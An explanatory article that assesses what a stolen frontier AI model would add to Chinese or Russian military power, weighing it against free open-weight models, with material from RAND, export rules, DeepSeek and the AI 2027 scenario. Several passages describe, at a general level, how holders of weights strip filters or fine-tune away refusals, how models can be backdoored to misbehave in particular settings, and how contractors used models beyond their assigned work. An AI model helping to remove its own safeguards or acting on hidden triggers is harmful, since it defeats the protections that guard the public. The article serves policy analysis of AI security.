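# What a stolen American AI model would add to Chinese or Russian military power

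## What a stolen model is compared with

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train several of these models and sell access to them, but keep the models on servers they control. Since at least 2023, analysts in the United States have worried that a rival state could steal such a model, and they usually name China. Part of the worry is that a stolen model might strengthen Chinese or Russian armed forces. How much it would help depends heavily on the models those forces can already use.

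### Model weights and what a copy allows

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure, called the architecture, for combining them with the text a user enters. Training sets the weights and is the expensive part. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate of thousands of chip-years of computing and a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The reported cost for Google's Gemini Ultra was nearly $200 million. The resulting weights take up some terabytes of storage, roughly what one or two external hard drives can hold.

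Whoever has a copy of that file can run the model without the developer's help or permission. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, calls access to the weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself", without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars. According to RAND, a thief also needs the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes (a thousand tokens make about 750 words). The architecture is a much smaller secret that more employees know, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how well the US government could detect and respond to AI threats, quotes a further qualification, that theft lets someone use the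 full model cheaply "in some (though not all) cases".

The equivalence also holds only for the model as it was when stolen. Making the next model takes techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, calls algorithmic insights. According to the report, such advances halved the computing needed for a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A weights file can reveal some of these techniques, but the rest of the knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. A state that stole only the weights would therefore have a copy of one version, while the developer would go on improving its models.

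Developers choose whether to release a model's weights. With a closed-weight model, such as those in Anthropic's Claude series, customers send requests over the internet to machines the developer controls and receive only the model's answers. The developer can watch for misuse, fix a fault for every user at once, and close accounts. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

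Someone who holds a model's weights can get around its safeguards, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, which draws on more than 100 experts. Some safeguards are filters on requests and answers. They are separate software, so an outsider who runs the weights can leave them out. Other safeguards come from training the model to refuse dangerous requests. A user with the weights can undo that by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on chosen examples.

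An army that stole a model would be in much the same technical position as one that had downloaded an open-weight model, except that the stolen model would probably be better and few others would have it. The army could run either model on a closed network, so that classified material never reached a foreign company, and could fine-tune it on its own documents and procedures. These are real military benefits, but any open-weight model already offers them for free.

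### Net assessment and uplift

Defence analysts call the comparison of two rivals' military strengths and weaknesses net assessment. A background paper for USAID, the American aid agency, reported disagreement in the literature about what the practice includes. At the time, the US Defense Department, which pioneered the term, had published no official definition. According to the think tank CNAS (2025), the Pentagon set up an Office of Net Assessment in 1973 to compare American and Soviet military power, including the trends and each side's areas of advantage. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to close the office in March 2025 and restored it at a lower rank that October, according to press reports listed in the encyclopedia entry *Office of Net Assessment*.

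Applying the method to a stolen model requires an analyst to count what each side can field and judge how each would react to the other. The central term is uplift, which means what the stolen model lets the thief do beyond the baseline. The baseline is the best model the thief could use without theft, whether domestic or foreign open-weight. Paid access to a closed American model is a poor substitute when the work is military, since the developer may see the requests and can end the service.

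Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) uses "uplift" differently, to mean how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it. That definition suits a company that wants to know whether AI is making attackers more dangerous. It would mislead here, because if a stolen model and a free one both do a task well, both could show a large uplift even though the theft added nothing. Bengio and colleagues discuss a closer concept for open-weight releases, "marginal risk", which is the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and other technologies.

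How much a stolen model adds depends on what the state could already use. Suppose a stolen model can complete 80 out of 100 engineering tasks that a weapons design bureau cares about. One state has no significant model of its own, and the best model it can use completes 10. A second state has a domestic model that is a few months behind the stolen one and completes 74. Stealing the same model lets the first state complete 70 more tasks and the second state six more. The second state's next model may well complete those six anyway.

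The first state in the example is becoming rare, because any state with enough chips can start from an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. However, a small average gap can hide a large gain on a single task. Six tasks are few, but one of them might be decisive, such as breaking a widely used form of encryption. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threaten cryptographic systems.

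### The five quantities

An assessment of what a stolen model is worth to a rival's armed forces needs estimates of five quantities:

1. The capability gap on the task, meaning how much better the stolen model does a particular military job than the baseline does.
2. The compute to run the model, meaning the chips and power that the thief would have to set aside for it.
3. The fielding time, from the day the thief obtains the model to the day military units use it.
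4. The time until the baseline catches up, after which the thief could have had the same ability without stealing.
5. The owner's response, meaning what the United States does once it knows or suspects that a rival has the model.

The gap has to be measured separately for each task because AI capabilities are uneven. Leading systems do well on some very hard problems but fail at simpler ones, and Bengio and colleagues warn that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict a model's real-world usefulness. A model's lead on a general test is therefore only a rough guide to its lead in tasks such as planning a supply route or reading a satellite image.

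Computing power has become harder to treat as a minor expense since RAND's 2024 figures, which put it at half a cent per thousand tokens. Developers now get much of their improvement on difficult problems by letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer, a technique that Bengio and colleagues call inference-time scaling. A thief who is short of chips would therefore get weaker results from the same weights than the developer gets.

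Analysts have to consider fielding time and catch-up time together, because a model that takes a year to field adds little if the baseline catches up in eight months. The theft itself might also shorten catch-up time, since a stolen model that writes good code might help the thief's engineers build better domestic models. That would raise the baseline against which analysts measure the stolen model. An estimate that assumes the theft doesn't affect the baseline's progress would miss this gain, which might be one of the larger ones.

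The owner's response is probably the hardest of the five to estimate. The United States could not recall the stolen file, but it would still have the model and could use it to find and repair the software flaws that the thief would probably look for first. It could also bring newer models into service sooner. These responses all depend on noticing the theft. *AI Emergency Preparedness* includes a nation-state's theft of weights from an American developer among the scenarios in its study of federal readiness.

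Theft could also weaken the owner directly. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to find vulnerabilities in closed models by studying similar open-weight ones; the same reasoning applies to stolen weights. If American forces relied on models closely related to the stolen one, the thief could search its copy for inputs that make those models fail. This would not count as uplift, because the thief's own forces would perform no better than before, but a net assessment would have to include it.

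### The public evidence

There is no real case from which to measure any of this. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND's 2024 report does count one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably a second, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Those models leaked to the public, so these cases are little help in estimating what a single state would gain from a copy it kept to itself.

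The incidents of 2026 that drew press attention do not supply a confirmed theft either:

- Contractors at data-labelling firms obtained an access key to Anthropic's systems and used models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, which was exposed for about two weeks. Nobody took weights, according to the company's own risk report, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.
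- Criminals who broke into the AI infrastructure company Fireworks in October took billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data", a phrase that leaves open what the data were, as reported by Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.
- Researchers from a small Indian security firm, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI, an episode that CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) presents as a sign of how vulnerable the leading laboratories are.

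In September 2026, the US government accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs without access to its weights. The accusation appears in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. A state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might never notice. According to a *Financial Times* report that Faisal summarises, security reviews in 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five levels on RAND's scale for protecting weights. That level should stop criminal groups but not skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying RAND had made them without access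 to its internal systems. But in its August risk report, Anthropic places state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws outside the scope of its current safeguards.

RAND's two reports deal with how to protect AI companies' secrets, and neither estimates what a thief would gain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that whether the stronger protections are worth their cost depends on the particular insight, the particular adversary and the wider course of AI development, and that "these are judgments that we do not attempt to make". They do say that theft of algorithmic insights could compress years of progress for an adversary, but that claim is about know-how and doesn't give a figure for the military value of one model's weights.

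The 2024 report is limited instead to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and to measures that AI companies themselves can take. It leaves aside planning for the harm that would follow if a model got out, but its chapter on scope contains no comparable refusal to judge what a theft would do. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, mostly information security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies, and used their answers chiefly to set security benchmarks and recommendations. In discussing which models are dangerous enough to need such protection, the report describes the assessment of large-scale risk to society as a field still in its early stages.

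## Before DeepSeek: estimates from 2023 to January 2025

American analysts who wrote about stolen models in 2023 and 2024 assumed that the United States was well ahead of China. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), says that many American open-weight models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, including "countries of concern", an official phrase for rivals such as China.

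That finding supports the belief that China had no comparable model. It also means that the best model available to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, was probably an American one that anybody could download. An estimate that compared a stolen model only with Chinese ones would therefore have overstated what the theft added. Estimates from the period rarely made even that comparison. Most compared theft with the cost of training a model from scratch, or assumed an American lead without measuring it.

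### The cost a thief avoids

RAND focused its 2024 report on weights because they are the product of everything that makes a frontier model expensive. Computing power is the best-known expense, but developers also need training data, rumoured to exceed ten terabytes for GPT-4, and improvements to algorithms. A rival that didn't steal the weights would need all three to produce equivalent ones.

Sella Nevo, the report's first-named author and the director of the RAND centre that produced it, estimated the saving in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. He said that someone who gets the weights bypasses "at least hundreds of millions of dollars", and probably much more once talent and infrastructure are counted. That is more than the nearly $200 million he cited for Gemini Ultra. He added that costs were rising fast, so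 the figure is best read as a rough order of magnitude for models of that time and the next few years. *Certified Safe* contains a projection that a single training run would cost a billion dollars by 2027 if trends held, in which case the saving from a theft would grow every year.

Training cost is a good measure of the thief's gain only if the thief would otherwise have trained the same model. One reason to doubt this for China is that money was probably not the main obstacle. Producing the weights of such a model takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a Commerce Department export rule. The United States had restricted sales of those chips to China since October 2022. If China could not get the chips, it could not have trained an equivalent model for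 $200 million, or perhaps at any price, and the training cost understates what the theft was worth.

The second reason, which works in the opposite direction, is that a government able to download a model nearly as good would not have spent the $200 million, so the theft would not have saved it that sum. The uplift would have been the difference in performance between the stolen model and the downloadable one, which a training budget does not measure.

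RAND mentions publicly released models only when it sets the limits of its study. It notes that once a developer has released a model, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. This is true of the released model itself, but the harder case is a closed model somewhat better than the best released one. The opening chapters compare stealing such a model only with reproducing its weights, not with using the best released model.

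Nevo came closer to estimating uplift when Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model would lose its value once the next generation appeared. He replied that theft might still give an attacker "years of advantage" over where they would otherwise have been. This is the right comparison, but he did not explain why he expected years rather than months. He thought the arrival of a better model was relevant to competition between countries over who has the most capable models. He worried more about somebody using a model to do something terrible, and a model that can help with that can still do so after its developer releases a better one.

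The distinction is useful for military work, with one amendment. A newer closed American model may help American forces defend against the stolen copy, but it doesn't reduce what the copy can do. The uplift ends when the baseline catches up. A PLA laboratory that needed a model for a single weapons-design problem might have finished before then, while a headquarters that wanted daily help with intelligence reports would have lost its advantage at that point.

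### Two papers that imagined a theft

Two policy papers from 2024 made stronger claims about the consequences. *Certified Safe*, which argues that access to a model's weights is equivalent to having trained it, also warns that theft of a frontier model "would be disastrous" given the American lead, and perhaps more so if the model came from a later generation better suited to military use.

The paper cites two pieces of evidence for the military part of this claim. The first is the Commerce Department's 2023 explanation of its chip controls, which linked advanced AI to faster and more accurate military decision-making, planning and logistics. The second is Donovan, a commercial product built on frontier language models, which the American company Scale AI marketed as a digital staff officer for national security. Both are reasonable evidence that general-purpose models have military uses,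 but they don't show how much better a closed model would do those jobs than a free one. *Certified Safe* uses the American lead as its baseline without giving its size. If the lead was two years, "disastrous" might be a fair word, but if it was six months, the claim would need a particular task on which those six months were decisive.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* describes a hypothetical theft. An American company has developed a model that can make long-term plans and run experiments at superhuman speed. The previous generation had already made the company's AI research two to three times faster, and early estimates suggest the new model will make it ten times faster. The company pauses development to work on safeguards, and during the pause a foreign power steals the weights. It uses the model to build still more powerful AI systems in the hope of overtaking the United States. The scenario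 ends with the foreign power either losing control of the system or keeping control and being able to carry out "advanced kinetic and cyber attacks on other countries".

The tenfold figure is an assumption of the story, and the paper presents its scenarios as plausible cases for testing federal readiness. If accurate, the figure means the thief could do a year's research in about five weeks, provided it had the chips for the experiments. The scenario is useful for a net assessment mainly because it includes this effect on the thief's later models. But it leaves out the models the foreign power already had, so it has no baseline. It also mentions the attacks at the end only in a phrase, with no account of which weapons or operations the model would improve.

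### American models in Chinese military research

Meanwhile, Chinese military researchers were working with American models they did not need to steal. Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's open Llama model. The researchers had described it in a paper that June. They fine-tuned the model for dialogue and question answering on military subjects, and meant it to help gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had little means of enforcing them.

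ChatBIT shows that the free baseline was above zero in 2024, but it is weaker evidence of how high that baseline was. According to Reuters, the researchers reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they defined performance or whether the tool was in service. They had added only about 100,000 military dialogue records. A Meta research executive called this a drop in the ocean compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most such models, although Meta had an obvious interest in minimising the matter. An early Llama of this size was much less capable than GPT-4 overall, so a stolen GPT-4 would probably have added a good deal.

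NTIA had described the same possibility in general terms in July. It reported that some foreign actors were already experimenting with AI for military and intelligence purposes. Possible uses it listed included signal detection, target recognition, combat simulation and drone swarms. Open weights suited such work because they cost little and could run where network connections were poor.

The NTIA report noted that adversaries might use closed models even when open ones were available. OpenAI had told the agency that it had disrupted hackers affiliated with foreign states who were using ChatGPT in cyber operations. The hackers may have found ChatGPT better than any model they could download, or more convenient, since ChatGPT's customers need no chips or engineers to run the model.

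### The marginal-risk test

NTIA wrote its report because President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had asked whether the government should restrict the release of powerful open-weight models. The agency received 332 public comments and settled on a test of marginal risk. It would count a risk against open weights only if the risk met three conditions:

1. It is greater when a model's weights are widely available than when they are closed.
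2. It is greater than the risk from less capable AI models and from other technologies, such as internet search engines.
3. It comes from models released in future, over and above the risk from weights that are already public.

The reason for the third condition is that nobody can recall a released model. If a released model can already help plan an artillery barrage, blocking a new model that does it equally well would not prevent that use. The government can prevent only the extra harm that the new model would make possible.

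NTIA designed the test for published weights, but most of it also applies to stolen ones. An analyst would replace the first condition with the question of what a thief can do with a private, modifiable copy that a paying customer cannot. The second condition matters because armies already have specialised software for many jobs that a language model might do. Applying the third means measuring how much the stolen model adds to the weights anyone can download, which is nearly the definition of uplift. That measure would be wrong only for a state whose own closed models were better than the best public ones.

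In July 2024 NTIA called the marginal risk of open models to military and intelligence research "unknown". It wrote that the trade-off between using American open models and doing domestic research was uncertain and depended on the country. Overall, it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government track how long capabilities take to appear in open models after they appear in leading closed ones, a lag it could describe only as likely to be "months or years".

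The agency also pointed out that most research on what models can do uses models that developers have already released. Such research establishes a baseline, but it cannot measure in advance what a future model would add. This problem is greater for theft, because the most valuable model to steal might be one that its developer had not yet released, and nobody outside the company would then be able to say how far above the baseline it was.

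### The AI Diffusion rule

The Biden administration turned part of this reasoning into regulation in its last days. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion rule, took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. Most of it concerned exports of advanced chips. It also created a new category in the US export control list, numbered 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, set out three steps for deciding whether a model fell into that category:

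1. Open weights were exempt. So were fine-tuned versions of open models, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit: 2 × 10²⁵ computational operations, or a quarter of the training total used in the third step, whichever was higher.
2. Closed weights came under control only if the developer had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.
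3. A closed model above that threshold was still exempt if it was less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model.

The threshold number of operations is a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach it, and 10,000 such chips running at full speed would take nearly four months. The bureau did not believe that any existing model met the control parameters but expected the most advanced models to do so soon, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025).

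For models that did qualify, companies needed a licence to send the weights anywhere in the world. An exception covered recipients in 18 allied countries and territories. It also let companies with headquarters there or in the United States keep weights in most other places, but not China, if they met security conditions. The bureau would presume that any other application should be denied. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies produced on advanced chips subject to US export controls. It placed no new limits on selling access to a model over the internet, which the government did not treat as the same danger as possession of the weights.

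#### The military rationale

The bureau based its military case on earlier findings. When it first restricted chip sales to China, in October 2022, it had concluded that foreign armed forces would use advanced AI to make decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. It also expected them to use AI in autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. The bureau also cited a February 2024 assessment by the Director of National Intelligence that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyber operations.

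The bureau thought weights needed particular care because even one diversion would make it hard to stop copies from spreading further. It called the potential risk from a single case "extreme", but its example was a terrorist organisation rather than a rival army. A terrorist group would usually start with far less capability than the PLA, so little can be inferred from the example about what China would gain. The bureau's published reasoning includes no estimate of how much better a rival's forces would perform with a controlled model.

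#### A baseline in law

The exemption in the third step contains the clearest statement of a baseline from this period. The bureau reasoned that the weights of the best open model are available to everyone, so anyone who wants a model for hostile purposes "will have no incentive to divert the model weights of less powerful closed models". It therefore set the uplift from stealing those closed models at zero and removed the control on them. The immediate purpose was to reduce the burden on American companies, but the legal test depended on how powerful the freely available models were.

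Under the detailed wording, a closed model was exempt if its developer had used fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best published one. An aggregate of widely used benchmarks was to determine whether models were equally capable. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt, even though it was over the basic threshold. If somebody published a better open model the next year, more closed models would become exempt. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, described the scale as floating upwards with published open-weight models.

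The exemption applied no matter who published the model, so a Chinese company could have freed an American company's weights from control by publishing a better model of its own.

The second step also rested on a judgment about alternatives. The bureau chose not to control models below 10²⁶ operations because it judged that controls would be ineffective when the weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. But it also judged that the best closed models were more powerful than the best open ones, because their developers had used more computing power and had proprietary advances that let them get more from the same amount. By the government's assessment, a thief in January 2025 would therefore have gained something by taking the best existing closed model, which the new control did not yet cover.

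The exemption had other weaknesses as a measure of military value. Because it relied on an average of benchmarks, it could have exempted a closed model that trailed the best open one overall but was well ahead at a specific task, such as finding software flaws. It also left out closed models in the thief's own country, so if the PLA had access to a Chinese model better than any public one, the legal baseline would have been too low. The bureau acknowledged that training computation was only a proxy for performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available.

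The rule did not last long enough for anyone to see how the moving line would work. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced it would rescind the rule. The department objected to the burden on American companies and to the second-tier status the rule gave dozens of countries. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as defunct.

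## DeepSeek in 2025 and the dispute over what theft would still add

On 20 January 2025, a week after the AI Diffusion rule took effect, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them better at mathematics and programming. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) rated R1 on a par with o1, a closed reasoning model that OpenAI had introduced the previous September. The licence let anyone copy, alter and sell R1. The company also released six smaller models it had trained on R1's outputs, and rated the two largest as equal to OpenAI's o1-mini.

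DeepSeek also explained much of its method. According to the technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the researchers started from V3, the company's existing general-purpose model, and trained an experimental version on problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. For R1 itself, the researchers added example conversations and further rounds of training to make the answers readable. A stolen weights file would have revealed much less of this method, so in that respect the free release was more useful than a theft.

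The release shocked the stock market, partly because DeepSeek reported spending only $5.6 million to train V3. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* points out that this figure covered only the final training run. Ordinary progress in algorithms and computing prices would have cut the cost of such a run to about $3 million by then. In this account, the real change was wider access, because anyone could download DeepSeek's models.

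R1's release improved the AI available to every armed force with the chips to run it. A thief who took o1 in September 2024 would have had about four months before a model with similar test scores became free to download. The comparison is rough, since DeepSeek chose the tests and none of them measured military work. For the PLA, the release also meant that a leading open-weight model was now Chinese.

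Armies outside China might hesitate to use DeepSeek's model. *Just Security* warns that a developer could train a model to behave well in most settings but insert flaws in particular ones, and that safety testing often misses this. Such an army might therefore start from a weaker model than the best one it could download. But the supply of downloadable models has grown. *Red Lines* (2026), a CNAS report, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable open-weight systems.

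### When free models are close behind

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post by Dave Banerjee that he describes as hastily written, briefly makes the argument that theft is now worth less. It lists reasons somebody might steal a frontier model, including to sell the weights to another government, perhaps for more than $100 million. Banerjee doubts that the weights would be worth much to a buyer if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind.

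He makes the point about resale, but it applies equally to an army that steals a model for its own use. It rests on three premises:

1. The army can run the best open-weight model for the same purpose.
2. That model trails the stolen one by only a couple of months.
3. The benefit of the theft is the extra ability the army has until a free model catches up.

The premise that the lead is only a couple of months is doubtful. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the closed frontier about six months ahead of the best open-weight model, and a 2026 article in Just Security says Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The difference matters because an army needs time to bring a stolen model into service. If that took two months, the army would get four months of benefit from a six-month lead and none from a two-month lead.

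The lead may also be longer on particular tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). However, a rival model from the Chinese company Moonshot followed ten weeks later.

Banerjee's other points mostly support the view that stealing a released model would add little. He argues that stolen weights help little in building the next model, unless the developer trained the stolen one on internal documents. He also lists removing the safeguards to use the model for weapons development or mass surveillance, but an open-weight model allows that too.

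In April 2026, Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, still ranked weights as the most important thing for AI companies to protect. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, based this mainly on the development costs that a thief avoids, as analysts had before R1. But a thief saves little when a similar model is free. Toner was advising Congress on protecting intellectual property, which has commercial value to its owner regardless of its military use.

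The third premise fails if a stolen model changes how fast the thief's own models improve, and Banerjee makes an exception for this case. His example is a hypothetical GPT-8 that OpenAI uses internally to make its AI research five times faster. A lagging country that stole GPT-8 could speed up its own research too, and might overtake the leader. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model that didn't speed up research might be less valuable to steal.

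### When theft is likely anyway

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* that DeepSeek's success should change views of the gap between the United States and China very little. His argument applies if AI that transforms the world arrives soon, because he then expects American companies to have weak security and China to steal their models and algorithmic secrets. China would then have models about as good as the American ones whether its own industry was strong or weak. He expects the United States to steal from Chinese companies if they take the lead and stop publishing their weights.

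Greenblatt thinks a state could easily steal future models that speed up the labour of AI research tenfold. Models that outperform top human experts would be harder to steal, but a state would probably still get them. He expects security to be good enough only for far more capable systems, partly because AI would help to provide it. If rivals have the same models, they differ in computing power, how long they take to adapt a model and how well they use it. He considers computing power the most important, since the models themselves can speed up the work of adapting and using them.

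The two claims are compatible because Greenblatt estimates what a state could do after a theft, while Banerjee estimates how much the theft would add. In the earlier example of 100 engineering tasks, a stolen model completed 80, a weak state's best available model completed 10 and a strong state's completed 74. After a theft, either state has a model that completes 80, but the theft adds 70 tasks for the weak state and only six for the strong one. DeepSeek could therefore greatly reduce what a theft would add for China without changing the capability China would have afterward.

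Greenblatt's conclusion requires theft to be very likely. Suppose a state improves its own models from 10 tasks to 74. If it has a 90 per cent chance of stealing the better model, that improvement raises the number of tasks it can expect to complete only from 73 to about 79. If the chance is 50 per cent, the improvement matters much more, raising the number from 45 to 77.

The evidence for such a high chance is thin. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen model weights. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) reports a strong consensus at workshops for security professionals that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. That supports the view that security is weak, but Greenblatt's argument requires much more than one theft in five years, because he expects rivals to obtain several important models in succession.

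Greenblatt concedes that a more competitive Chinese industry would probably adapt stolen models faster, because its engineers would already have experience with similar ones. This could offset some of the fall in uplift. If free models are 12 months behind a stolen model and an army needs eight months to field it, the army has four months' use of it before a free model is as good. If the lag shrinks to six months and fielding time to two, the army still has four months.

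He also concedes that security looks less appealing, especially politically, when the rival has good models of its own. Dean similarly forecast that American developers would give security a lower priority in 2025 because DeepSeek had brought open-weight models closer to the frontier. A smaller gap could therefore make theft both easier and less useful. Dean expected security to become a higher priority again in 2026, when models would start to speed up AI research and a lead of a few months could grow. Greenblatt still considers better security important, particularly before AI becomes far more capable than people.

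### Models that developers keep to themselves

Developers usually spend some months testing a model, correcting faults and, increasingly, using it for their own programming and research before they release it. In The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, Covino and Delaney argue that the theft of these internal models is the real danger to the United States. Writing after DeepSeek's release, they cite estimates that China was only seven to ten months behind. They expect internal models to become more attractive targets as that gap closes.

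According to the commentary, a stolen internal model could strengthen China's armed forces, help its hackers find software flaws and speed up its AI research. Chinese developers could also train smaller, cheaper models on its outputs, as DeepSeek did with R1's, and so get more out of a limited supply of chips.

Covino and Delaney note that the PLA already uses American open models, which shows that it would be willing to use a stolen one, but not how much it would gain. Their evidence on capability is also indirect. They report, for example, that models' success rate on real programming tasks rose from 20 to 70 per cent between early 2024 and early 2025. A rise that fast suggests that a few months' lead can be valuable, but it does not measure how far internal models are ahead of public ones.

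AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gives an example of that distance. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had a model that had reached gold-medal standard in the world's leading mathematics competition, which it would not release for months. The article argues that a country that steals only released models will always be behind, and that to reach the leading edge it would have to steal a model as soon as the developer had trained it.

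Simple arithmetic supports this, with a qualification. Suppose a developer keeps each model for four months before release. If the best free model is eight months behind the best released model, it is 12 months behind the best unreleased one. If the first gap shrinks to two months, the second shrinks to six. Stealing an unreleased model then gives three times the lead of stealing a released one, up from one and a half times, but the lead from the unreleased model has fallen from 12 months to six. Unreleased models have become the better target mainly because released ones have lost so much of their value.

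Developers also now release some models only to selected users. In June 2026, the White House restricted access to one of these, Anthropic's Mythos, partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used it, according to a source quoted in Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026). The basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Even if the suspicion was correct, the group had used the model without obtaining its weights.

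### The theft in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of how AI might develop, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe the theft of an unreleased model month by month. They based the scenario on trends, expert comments and about 25 tabletop exercises. They present it as one of many possible futures and say their uncertainty increases sharply after 2026. The scenario is useful here because it works through the consequences of a theft in unusual detail, with numbers that readers can dispute.

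In mid-2026 of the scenario, the fictional American company OpenBrain is about six months ahead of its fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent. China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Its intelligence agencies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, since the company would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders have to decide whether to steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one.

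They wait, and by January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of the company's progress on algorithms. Agent-2 is also nearly as good at hacking as the best humans, and OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. The company keeps the model for its own research, and China steals it in February. Russia also tries to steal it but fails.

The United States detects the theft, and the President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. By August, DeepCent has put Agent-2 to work and trained it further, and China is two months behind instead of six. Its models multiply the normal pace of algorithmic progress by ten, while OpenBrain's multiply it by 25. DeepCent advances at about half OpenBrain's speed, mainly because it has less computing power.

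The reduction from six months to two may understate the theft's effect, because OpenBrain's research accelerates throughout 2027 and DeepCent would probably have fallen further behind without Agent-2. Both of the scenario's endings include the theft, however, so readers cannot compare them with a version in which it failed. The scenario describes a gain in AI research, with DeepCent using the stolen model to improve its own systems, but it gives no example from the months after the theft of Chinese forces using Agent-2 in a weapon, a headquarters or an operation.

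#### Whether to steal again

Readers asked why China steals only one model. In an online discussion, a contributor to the scenario called the decision a toss-up and gave two main reasons against a second theft. OpenBrain and the US government could quickly make another theft much harder and slower. China was also only two or three months behind for the rest of 2027, so it would gain too little for a second theft to be worth attempting.

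The delay alone could make a second theft pointless. In the scenario, OpenBrain's new security measures mean that a similar theft would take more than three months. The stolen model would be at least three months old when the thief could first run it, and a country two months behind would by then have a better model of its own.

It is less clear whether a faster theft would be worthwhile, because AI advances far more in a month in mid-2027 than in a month in 2025. In the scenario, OpenBrain's models multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by ten in June and by 25 in August, so a two-month lag equals between 20 and 50 months of progress at the ordinary human pace. That progress could be very valuable to a country with enough chips to exploit it. Another commentator on the scenario thought that China would probably have stolen a second model.

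A state that expects only one chance to steal a model also has a reason to leave released models alone. Banerjee mentions this possibility too, although he would not be surprised if attackers got many chances. A state that used its only chance on a model it could match for free within months would be unable to take one that speeds up research.

### Direct use and faster research

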